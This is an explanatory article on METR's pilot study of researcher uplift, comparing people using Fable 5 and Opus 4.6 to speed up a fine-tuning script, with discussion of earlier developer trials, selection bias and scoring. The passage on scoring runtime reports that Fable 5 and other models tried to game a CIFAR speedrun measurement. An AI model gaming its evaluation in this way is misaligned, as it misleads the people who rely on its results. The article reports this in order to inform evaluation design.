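# METR's pilot study of researcher uplift: Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on one fixed research task

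## What did METR test, and what is researcher uplift?

On 30 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot experiment on how much faster people do AI research with a better AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* compares two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Each participant got one of the two at random and had eight hours to make the same machine-learning code, a fine-tuning script, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

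### METR and its interest in the speed of research

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and is pronounced "meter". It studies the most advanced AI agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its past research measured what agents can do. Its funding comes mainly from donations. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them, including from Anthropic.

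METR cares about the speed of research because of a possible feedback loop. AI researchers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If a better model lets them finish that work sooner, they find improvements to the next model sooner, and that model speeds them up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early part of this loop inside the company, which is speeding up its work by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic expects that this trend, taken far enough, would lead to a system that designs its own successor, though it does not regard this as inevitable. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, in some economic models, automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

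Nobody knows how strong the feedback loop is. In METR's July 2026 note on recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham break the loop into separate links and ask whether together they could sustain an acceleration in AI progress. Progress might speed up for a while and then slow down again because researchers run short of data, computing power or experiments to learn from. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about the link between model capability and algorithmic progress, which is how much better models speed up improvements in the methods for building and training AI. An experiment that times researchers working with different models gives evidence about part of that link.

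METR has also tried to study the loop from inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. A small experiment on commercially available models is more modest, but it lets METR pick the task and control who gets which model without depending on a developer's confidential records.

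### What uplift means

Uplift is the change in what a person achieves, or how fast they achieve it, that comes from using an AI system. An uplift figure means little unless it states what is being compared. For example, if a baker makes 30 loaves an hour with a new mixer, 20 with the old one and 10 by hand, the new mixer gives an uplift of 1.5 times over the old mixer and 3 times over working by hand. METR's figure of 1.8 is like the first of these, because it compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and not with working without AI.

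Researcher uplift is the same idea applied to people who do research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, defines it more exactly in a July 2026 note on Anthropic's code output (Kwa, 2026). A serial uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything they do. A parallel uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having twice as many researchers. The two can differ because some work can't be sped up by adding people. For example, a second baker doesn't get the first loaf out of the oven any sooner. METR's pilot times how long a person takes to reach a given result, so it is closer to measuring serial uplift, but it covers a single activity, while Kwa's definition covers all of a researcher's work.

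Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would not show how much faster an AI company as a whole advances, because the company also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up equals the speed-up of the researchers' labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of the company's research. The exponents are estimates, and other researchers might choose different ones, but it is hard to dispute that the company would speed up less than its researchers if they had to share the same computing power.

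### The terms of the experiment

METR's pilot is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns treatments at random. In the bakery, the owner tosses a coin for each baker to decide who uses the new mixer. If the bakers chose for themselves, the keenest might all take it, and their extra loaves would partly reflect their own skill. With a coin toss, the two groups differ only by the mixer and by luck, though luck can still matter a lot when the groups are small.

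All participants worked on the same fixed task, scored by the same rule. If they had chosen their own tasks, those with the better model might have chosen different kinds of work, making the results hard to compare. In a February update on its experiments with software developers, METR (2026) reported that some developers had begun to attempt different types of tasks once they had AI agents, leaning towards what the agents do well.

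A hybrid run is one attempt at the task by a person working with an AI model. The person can choose what to try, read the results, and stop the model when it goes down a bad path. In an AI-only run, the model makes the attempt with no person steering it. The headline figure of 1.8 comes from hybrid runs, so it measures the combined performance of people and models, and doesn't show how much the people added.

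The eight hours are active human time, meaning the time a person spends working on the task rather than the time that passes on the clock. The distinction matters with AI agents because a person can give an agent an instruction and leave it to work through lunch. Agents also make active time harder to measure, since a developer running several agents on different jobs at once cannot easily say how long any one job took. METR ran into this difficulty in its earlier experiments. The 4.4 hours also measure human effort, so they do not show how long the Fable 5 runs lasted on the clock or how much the model's work cost.

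### Fine-tuning and the runtime of a script

A language model gets its general abilities from a long, expensive first round of training on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on a few thousand old discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the same form.

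Safety researchers also use fine-tuning. In an April 2026 experiment listed on METR's *Notes* page, METR staff tested how well models follow instructions about the reasoning they write before answering. They fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples of following such instructions. The models' average compliance rate on a different set of tasks then rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

The fine-tuning script is the program that does this training. It loads the model and the examples, runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and moves on to the next batch. The runtime is how long the program takes from start to finish.

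Researchers care about runtime because they usually run such a script more than once, trying other examples, another rate of adjustment or another starting model. They usually need one result before they can choose what to try next. In an eight-hour day, a researcher can complete four such runs if each takes two hours, or sixteen if each takes half an hour. The chips also cost money for every hour they run, so a faster script allows more experiments on a fixed budget.

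A training script can be slow for many reasons. The chips may sit idle while the program fetches data, process the blank filler added to make short examples as long as the others, or calculate to more decimal places than the training needs. To speed the script up, someone has to find what is slow, change the code, run it again and check that the training still works properly. An AI model can help with each of these steps. The result is also easy to score by timing the new version.

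METR had previously used a related task to test models. Its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a popular public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). The pilot uses a similar problem but adds people and measures their time.

### The two models

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. According to its *Claude Opus 4.6* page, the model ranked second of 155 on that index at release and 37th of 240 by November. Opus 4.6 was still not a weak comparison, since it was Anthropic's flagship at launch. Dubach (2026) notes that the launch also brought "Agent Teams" to Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with AI.

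Fable 5 followed about four months later, on 9 June 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release gave everyone access to a tier of model that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. In its launch announcement, Anthropic ranked Fable 5 above all its earlier generally available models. This was a company's judgement of its own product, but outside tests pointed the same way. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs, Opus 4.6 scored 27% and Fable 5 scored 88%.

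*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of tests and reactions, includes an early result from a task similar in subject to METR's. In a test by the group Thoughtful, Fable 5 had to train a weaker model to solve a puzzle. It worked for 17 hours with no human involved and scored 34%, while every other leading model averaged under 4%.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with automatic filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Mowshowitz, the filters also caught some advanced machine-learning requests, and users of Anthropic's API then got an error instead of a substitute answer. If anything like this happened to METR's participants, it would have slowed the Fable 5 group and made the measured gap smaller.

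Fable 5 was on the market for three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw it, after the government learned of a way to get round its safeguards. Anthropic told customers it was working to restore access, and later announced that Fable 5 was available again.

By the time METR's note appeared, Anthropic had replaced both models. Dubach reported on 7 November that Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.1 for demanding reasoning and long agentic runs, and that Opus 4.6 remained available only as a legacy model that could be retired from 5 February 2027. On 9 November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model at Fable 5.1's tier, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked, as a script's runtime can. That same month Hong (2026), in *How good are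 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch AI's index. The pilot therefore measures the difference between a February model and a June model, both of which had been surpassed by late November.

### The status of the note

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud are the note's two named contributors. METR publishes its main results as research posts and rougher work in a separate series of notes. It labels the notes as unpolished and warns that they get less review than the research posts and do not necessarily reflect the views of METR as a whole.

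The last warning has some basis, because researchers at METR have disagreed about uplift before. When Kwa argued in his July note that researcher uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2 times, he said at the outset that others at METR disagreed. He also included an objection from his colleague Nate Rush, who thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. The 1.8 figure comes from the same series. Bravansky and Mahamud present their study as a pilot of a method, so it tested the design as well as the two models.

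## Why compare two AI models instead of AI with no AI?

METR's earlier uplift experiments compared work with AI to work without it. This comparison measures how much AI helps at all, which is what most people want to know. It gave METR a usable answer in early 2025, but a year later METR no longer trusted the method, mainly because too many software developers refused to work without AI.

### The 2025 trial

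Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real programming tasks for METR and could use AI on only some of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had an average of five years of experience with their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

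METR deliberately had the developers do their own work. Several earlier experiments had found large gains from AI on artificial tasks. For example, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a very basic web server and measured a 56% speed-up. Becker and colleagues objected that most software development looks nothing like this, and that the models had probably been trained on a lot of similar code. Other researchers had counted lines of code or finished changes in real workplaces, but AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

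Each developer in METR's trial listed tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

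The trial divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time with AI forbidden, then subtracted one. A result of −50% would mean that AI halved the time, and 0% would mean that it made no difference. The result was +19%, meaning that work took longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, with tasks taking 34% longer when AI was allowed. But the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks chosen by coin toss to allow AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used those forecasts to correct for the difference, which lowered the estimate to 19%. The same imbalance can arise in any experiment where people work on different tasks.

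The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points on work they had just done themselves, which is a good reason to run an experiment instead of asking people how much AI helps them.

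Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of their output. These factors may not apply to a newcomer on a small project, or to a better model, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their setting.

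### The follow-up that began in August 2025

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see how newer tools had changed the results. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and younger projects. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again chose at random whether to allow AI on each task, but it now paid developers $50 an hour.

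In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the method. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained, they believed the new data gave an unreliable signal of what AI was doing for developers. One of the five contributors was Khalid Mahamud, who went on to co-write the pilot note. METR (2026) published the estimates all the same:

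| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The −18% figure comes only from the ten developers who were still willing to do part of their work without AI, which makes the large change from +19% hard to interpret. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, based largely on conversations with participants. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

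The main problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

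The pay cut probably made this worse. Someone might accept slower work for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR attributed most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so its data can't cleanly separate their effects.

People who work with agents are hard to time, which added to the uncertainty. If a developer gives an agent ten minutes of instructions, spends an hour on something else and then checks the result for ten minutes, the task took 20 minutes or 80, depending on how they count. Such mistakes can make AI look better or worse than it is.

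METR also found other problems that it judged less severe. Some developers produced work of a different quality with AI, such as work with more tests or documentation, and comparing hours does not measure that difference. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

### How missing tasks shrink the measured gain

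Selection bias arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases the study is meant to describe. A random draw doesn't prevent it, because the draw applies only to the tasks that people submit.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to four and a half hours each and the other four to one hour each. All ten tasks take 50 hours by hand. With AI, the first six take 27 hours and the rest take four, for a total of 31. The true saving is 19 hours, or 38%.

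Now suppose the developer doesn't want to do those last four tasks by hand and never submits them. The study then includes only the six tasks on which AI helps a little, which take 30 hours by hand and 27 with AI. The 10% saving is correct for those six tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting a thousand developers who behave this way would narrow the confidence interval around 10% without removing the bias.

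Missing people have the same effect as missing tasks. If a colleague for whom AI halves the time of every task declines to take part, the study loses the person who would have shown the largest speedup. Unfinished tasks can bias the result in the same direction. If developers abandon the longest tasks only when they have to work by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks are shorter, and working by hand looks faster than it is.

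METR therefore thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain. It also noted that a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits how wrong the estimates can be. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, whose productivity matters most for a forecast of AI research. METR also expected the problem to grow as models improved.

Paying people enough to accept every task would bring the missing cases back, but it might not give a good baseline. *Cyborg evals*, a post on human-plus-AI testing, points out that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it. In its example, a task that took a person eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If an engineer using AI finishes the task in four hours, AI appears to make them five times as fast, but compared with the 2024 time they are only twice as fast. This error overstates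 uplift, while selection bias understates it, and there's no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Recruiting engineers who have never used AI doesn't help much either, because few are left and they aren't typical.

### What changes when everybody has AI

When METR announced the redesign, the options it listed included shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. METR still described the fixed-task version as a comparison of people with AI and people without it. A fixed task would have stopped developers from holding back tasks, but anyone who hated working without AI could still have refused to join. The METR pilot used a fixed task and also replaced the no-AI condition with an older model.

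This second change deals with most of the refusals. Developers who join the follow-up have to do about half of their tasks without AI, while those who join the pilot only risk getting Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship a few months earlier. A few people might still refuse, but they would be giving up much less. The change also lets both groups work the way they are used to, so the baseline isn't distorted by people who are out of practice at working without AI.

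Fixing the task prevents developers from selecting which tasks enter the study. In the invented example, the developer could no longer hide the four tasks on which AI helps most, because METR picks the task. Neither group can get harder work by chance, so the study doesn't need the kind of correction that took the 2025 estimate from 34% to 19%. A single scoring rule also deals with differences in quality. If the score is the script's runtime, extra documentation doesn't count for either group.

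However, the fixed task makes it harder to separate a model's effect from differences in participants' skill. In both earlier experiments, each developer worked on some tasks with AI and some without, so a fast developer made both sides look faster. In the pilot, each participant works with only one model, so if the better engineers happen to land in the Fable 5 group, their skill counts as uplift. METR had already noted in February that assigning people rather than tasks to a condition makes an effect harder to detect. Such an experiment needs more participants to reach the same precision.

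Giving each participant one task only partly improves the measurement of time. Participants can't switch to another task from the study while an agent is running, but the result still depends on how well the count of active human time separates working from waiting.

Comparing two models also reduces two other problems, though it doesn't eliminate them. One is that participants may break the rules. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and several worried about this. One compared such studies with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Participants in an uplift study can easily open an AI model in their browser. In METR's 2025 trial, a check of 54 screen recordings found three cases of forbidden AI use. Someone assigned Opus 4.6 could also open a stronger model, but they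 have less reason to do so than someone with no AI.

The other problem is that people who expect a tool to help may try harder with it. The practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that it is often infeasible to hide from participants whether they are using AI. With two models, a researcher could at least try to hide which one a participant is using, although a regular user might recognise it by how it writes or how much it gets done.

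### What the comparison gives up

Because it compares two AI models, the pilot doesn't estimate uplift over unaided work. If a person without AI would need 16 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, then Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast on this task, and Fable 5, at 4.4 hours, makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If the unaided person would also need eight hours, the pilot's figure would be the same, but Opus 4.6 would add nothing and Fable 5 would make people only 1.8 times as fast.

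This loss is smaller than it may seem, because "no AI" was never a fixed baseline. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that a control group always has some technology. Before AI assistants, for example, programmers had editors that completed words for them. The pilot's baseline is at least a specific model with a release date.

A baseline that moves with every new model carries its own risk, though, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem: each step looks modest, and nobody notices the total change. Three successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would multiply to about 5.8. In principle, researchers could recover the long-run change by running such comparisons one after another and multiplying the results. But this only works if the task and the standard of performance stay comparable, and each comparison adds uncertainty to the total. Each one also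 costs money because, as one practitioner pointed out, an uplift study needs new participants and can't simply be rerun on another model like an automated test.

The restriction to one task is the bigger compromise, and METR itself made the argument against it in 2025. Speeding up a fine-tuning script is much closer to real research than writing a toy web server, but it is still a single problem chosen in advance. The needs of an actual project are messier, and that messiness caused much of the 2025 slowdown.

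A fixed task also excludes task substitution, the change in what people choose to do once AI makes some tasks faster. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, which is how much more the work is worth after people change which tasks they do. Under some simplifying assumptions, uplift on old tasks is the smallest and uplift on new tasks the largest, with uplift in value between them.

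If a bakery's new mixer is especially good with heavy dough, the baker will start making more brioche. Timing the baker on last year's orders understates the mixer's value because it ignores the extra brioche, while timing them on this year's orders overstates it because the baker would never have made so much brioche by hand. An experiment with a single task measures the speed-up on that task, but not how much more of that work people would take on or what the change would be worth to them.

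### A proposal to test every new model

Before METR published its pilot, *Cyborg evals* and its companion post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, had both proposed timing people with the current model against people with the next one, which is essentially what the pilot did. Both posts use "cyborg" to mean a person working with AI. The LessWrong post calls for a larger study than the pilot, in which engineers would work through about 50 tasks each time an important model appears, with the tasks renewed every few months.

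The post gives a provisional cost of roughly $10,000 per model. If 50 tasks take an engineer with AI an average of one hour each, that works out to about $200 an hour. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in 2025, wages would be $7,500. The post also says that timing each task reliably might take two or three engineers, which would double or triple the cost, and that experts in a field such as AI research could cost ten times as much. Each new test would also need different engineers, because people are faster at a task they have seen before.

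The pilot has no baseline for unaided work. The post suggests using the hours an engineer would have needed in 2022, before AI assistants were common. For example, it estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would have taken 80 hours. If an engineer with a new model finished it in eight, the uplift relative to a 2022 engineer would be tenfold, and next year's model could be measured against the same baseline. Nobody would have to work without AI today, because the baseline would come from old records of people doing timed tasks.

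The weakness is that the records have to cover tasks the models didn't see in training, and few such collections exist. The post recommends the timed tasks that METR had already gathered to test AI agents, but acknowledges that these tasks no longer reflect the work that matters and that AI can now do them alone. According to the post, researchers should learn something from such comparisons about the models of 2026 and 2027, but probably little about later ones.

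The post also proposes comparing people who have AI with AI working alone, to find out when people stop adding anything. According to *Cyborg evals*, this has already happened in chess, where teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone from 2005 to 2007 but had no advantage from 2017 onward.

For such tests, *Cyborg evals* recommends tasks with a wide range of possible scores, such as optimisation problems, so that a better model can always do better. METR's task fits this well, since a script can nearly always run a little faster. But AI companies also like tasks that are easy to score, because they can train their next model on them. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* warns that comparisons between successive models will therefore tend to show a larger speed-up than engineers get in their actual work. The paper suggests that researchers might be able to measure this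 bias and correct for it. METR used only one task, so it can't check the size of the bias against another kind of work.

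## How was the pilot run, and what did it find?

The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which left about 3.6 hours to improve the script further.

METR's figure of 1.8 measures how much faster people worked, not how much faster the script became. Suppose the script took 60 minutes at the start, and the Opus 4.6 group got it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work, while the Fable 5 group got there after 4.4 hours. The script would run three times as fast, but the speed-up from Fable 5 would be 1.8 times. It would still be 1.8 times if both groups had only got the script down to 50 minutes in those same times.

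### What makes a fine-tuning script faster

A fine-tuning script repeats the same step many times, so its runtime is roughly its startup time plus the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. In an invented example, a script takes 10 minutes to start and then runs 1,000 steps of 3 seconds each, for a total of 60 minutes. Each step spends 1 second preparing data, 1.5 seconds calculating and 0.5 seconds passing results between graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation.

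Data loading is often the easiest part to fix. If the script prepares each batch of examples only after the GPUs finish the previous one, the GPUs sit idle for a second every step. The script can instead prepare the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one. This cuts the runtime by 1,000 seconds, to about 43 minutes, without changing the training calculations.

Communication matters when a script uses several GPUs. Each GPU usually works on different examples, and then they average their adjustments so that all copies of the model stay identical. The GPUs calculate these adjustments from the model's last layer back to its first, so they can send the later layers' results while still working on the earlier ones. If this overlap saves the whole half second, the invented script takes 35 minutes.

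Batching determines how much of the computation is useful. Suppose a batch has four examples with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes). If the script pads the short examples to match the longest, the GPUs process 4,000 positions, of which only 1,600 hold text. Putting the three short examples together in a single row of 1,000 halves the work. But the script then has to keep the model from using one example's text when it processes another, or it will train on text that doesn't belong together.

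Larger batches can also keep the GPUs busier, but the script then updates the model fewer times for the same number of examples. Larger batches can therefore change the trained model as well as the training speed.

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and modern GPUs can multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. But lower precision also means more rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, so a small adjustment to the model can disappear. To avoid this, programmers often do most of the calculation in 16 bits but keep a 32-bit copy of the model for the adjustments.

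These changes also affect one another. If lower precision halves the invented script's calculation time from 1.5 seconds to 0.75, each step still takes a full second, because the GPUs have to wait that long for the next batch to be prepared. The runtime falls to about 27 minutes, and the 10-minute start-up, once a sixth of the total, is now more than a third. Someone working on the script has to measure it again after every large change, since a different part may now be the slowest.

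Each test run also gets shorter as the script improves, so a model that finds the large savings first leaves its user more time to try ideas for smaller ones.

### How runtime becomes a score

Runtime works as a score only if the hardware and the training result stay the same. A newer GPU would speed up the script without any work from the participant. The easiest way to cut runtime is to train less, since a script that skips half the examples finishes in about half the time. The scoring rule therefore must specify what the faster script still has to produce.

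One solution is to require the same trained model as before, apart from small rounding differences. This allows better engineering but no new training methods. Another is to set a quality target and allow any method that reaches it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, uses the second approach to test AI models working alone. The AI models had to train a neural network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, as quickly as possible on a single A100 GPU. A quality target leaves more room for research ideas, but it also lets a participant optimize narrowly for the test.

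Fable 5 did best in that experiment, which also included Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three models tried to game the measurement, so a speed task needs checks that neither the participant nor the model can change. The organisers can rerun the final script on a clean machine, time it from outside the script, and test the trained model on examples it has never seen. In a hybrid run, the person may also notice that the model cheated, but only if they read its changes carefully.

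Timing is also slightly noisy. If the same script takes from 291 to 300 seconds on different runs, one run isn't enough to tell whether a change saved three seconds. Repeating the measurement helps, but it uses GPU time.

When researchers average several people's results, the scoring scale can affect when one group appears to catch up with another. If one participant gets the script down to 10 minutes and another to 40, the ordinary average is 25 minutes. An average that treats every halving of the runtime as an equal gain gives 20 minutes. A third script that takes 22 minutes would be faster than the first average but slower than the second.

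Even a well-checked score doesn't measure everything that makes code useful. In a March 2026 note, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A fine-tuning script can likewise be fast and correct but hard for the next researcher to read and change. If a team uses the script every day, this could cancel out some of the time saved.

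### The similar task in RE-Bench

METR had used a task like this before. One of the tasks in RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks it published in November 2024, is to make a fine-tuning script faster. The descriptions match, but the pilot may have used a different script or scoring rule.

RE-Bench came out well over a year before either model in the pilot, so both models' training data could have included discussions of the task. If Fable 5 memorized more of these discussions than Opus 4.6, some of its lead would come from memorization and wouldn't carry over to a new script.

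RE-Bench tasks give the participant a number to improve. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) points out that these tasks omit the part of research in which someone chooses a hypothesis. The pilot's task omits it too, because METR has already decided that the script's speed is the thing to work on. A participant still has to guess why the script is slow and test the guess.

METR has also used RE-Bench to calculate time horizons, its measure of how long a task AI can handle. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR ran each model about eight times on every task in RE-Bench and two other collections, and timed people on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks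 that take a human expert two hours.

### How people spend eight hours with an AI model

A time horizon doesn't measure how much faster a person works with the model. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limits that researchers would also need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. The pilot measures the total of these times directly.

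A better model doesn't necessarily shorten all of these activities. METR warned that a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. If a person steps in five times for twelve minutes each instead of ten times for six, they still spend an hour. On a speed task, the older model might make a mistake that crashes the script at once, while the newer one might make a subtle mistake that slightly damages the trained model and takes longer to find.

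Counting only active human time favors models that can work longer without help. Suppose one model can work for 20 minutes before it needs help and another can work for three hours, and the person spends 20 minutes on instructions and checks each time. Eight active hours allow 24 rounds, in which the first model does eight hours of work and the second does 72. If the person does nothing on the task while the model works, the total time is 16 hours with the first model and 80 with the second.

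The second model would look much better in active human time even if it worked no faster. That helps a researcher who has other things to do, but is less useful to one who needs the result tomorrow or has to pay for the GPUs. Fable 5 can work alone for many hours, as it did in Thoughtful's 17-hour test, so longer unattended work could plausibly explain some of its lead. Better ideas and fewer mistakes could also produce the same 4.4 hours.

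AI-only runs on the same script would help separate the model's contribution from the person's. METR already tests models alone this way on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. If Fable 5 could match the hybrid runs without help, people would have spent much of those 4.4 hours supervising work that didn't need them. If it fell well short, people's judgement would still be an important part of the result.

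## What does a 1.8-times speed-up mean, and how certain is it?

Whatever mix of human and model effort lies behind it, the 1.8 comes from comparing two curves. Let O(t) be the average score of the Opus 4.6 group after t hours of active human time, and F(t) the average score of the Fable 5 group. The reference performance is O(8), the score the Opus 4.6 group had when its time ran out. The speed-up depends on t*, the time at which the Fable 5 group had the same average score:

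F(t*) = O(8)

speed-up = 8 / t*

METR found that t* was roughly 4.4 hours. The speed-up is therefore 8/4.4, or about 1.8, so people with Fable 5 needed about 45% less active time.

### A gap in time and a gap in score

An invented example shows how this differs from comparing final scores. Let the score be the natural logarithm of how many times faster the script has become, so an untouched script scores 0. Suppose the two groups improve like this:

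O(t) = 0.5 ln(1 + t)

F(t) = 0.65 ln(1 + t)

Both curves rise quickly and then flatten, as they would if people found the largest savings first. After eight hours the Opus 4.6 group scores 1.10, meaning a script that took 60 minutes now takes 20. The Fable 5 group reaches 1.10 when ln(1 + t) is 1.69, which is after 4.4 hours, so the speed-up is 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

After eight hours, the Fable 5 group scores 1.43 and has cut the script's running time to 14.4 minutes. Its score is 30% higher than the Opus 4.6 group's, and its script takes 28% less time to run. These gaps come from the same curves as the 1.8-times speed-up, but they look smaller because an extra hour late in the day improves the score only a little. A modest lead in score therefore corresponds to many hours of work. The Opus 4.6 group would need 16.4 hours to reach 14.4 minutes.

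Hours are also easier to interpret than points. Rescaling the score axis changes the gap in score between the two average curves, but one curve still reaches the same level at 4.4 hours as the other does at eight.

### The speed-up depends on the reference point

In the same example, the Fable 5 group matches the Opus 4.6 group's four-hour score after 2.4 hours, a speed-up of only 1.6. It matches the two-hour score after 1.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.5. The speed-up changes with the point of comparison, even though the models are the same.

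The speed-up would be the same at every reference point only if F(t) = O(1.8t), meaning that Fable 5 makes every part of the work 1.8 times as fast. Other patterns also give 1.8 at eight hours. For example, Fable 5 might find all the obvious improvements immediately, saving 3.6 hours, and then be no better than Opus 4.6. The table shows the speed-up each pattern would give at other reference points.

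| Invented pattern | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 30% higher throughout | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| All work 1.8 times as fast | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 hours saved at the start, nothing later | 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The patterns give widely different estimates for longer projects. A job that takes a working week with Opus 4.6 would take about 16 hours with Fable 5 in the first pattern and about 36 in the last. The eight-hour figure fits both. Scores from earlier in the day would help to tell the patterns apart by showing whether the Fable 5 group was still pulling ahead or had gained its whole lead in the first hour.

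The 1.8-times figure may also understate the speed-up, because the score at 4.4 hours comes from people in the Fable 5 group who knew they had eight hours. With a 4.4-hour deadline, they might have skipped slow rewrites in favor of quicker savings and matched the reference performance even sooner.

### When the script can hardly get faster

The formula can overstate the speed-up when scores approach a ceiling. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group gets the script down to 20 minutes after five hours and finds nothing more to improve in the remaining three. If the Fable 5 group gets the same result after four hours, the formula gives 8/4, a speed-up of 2, because it counts all eight of the Opus 4.6 group's hours. A fairer figure would be 5/4, or 1.25, since that group needed only five hours to get the result.

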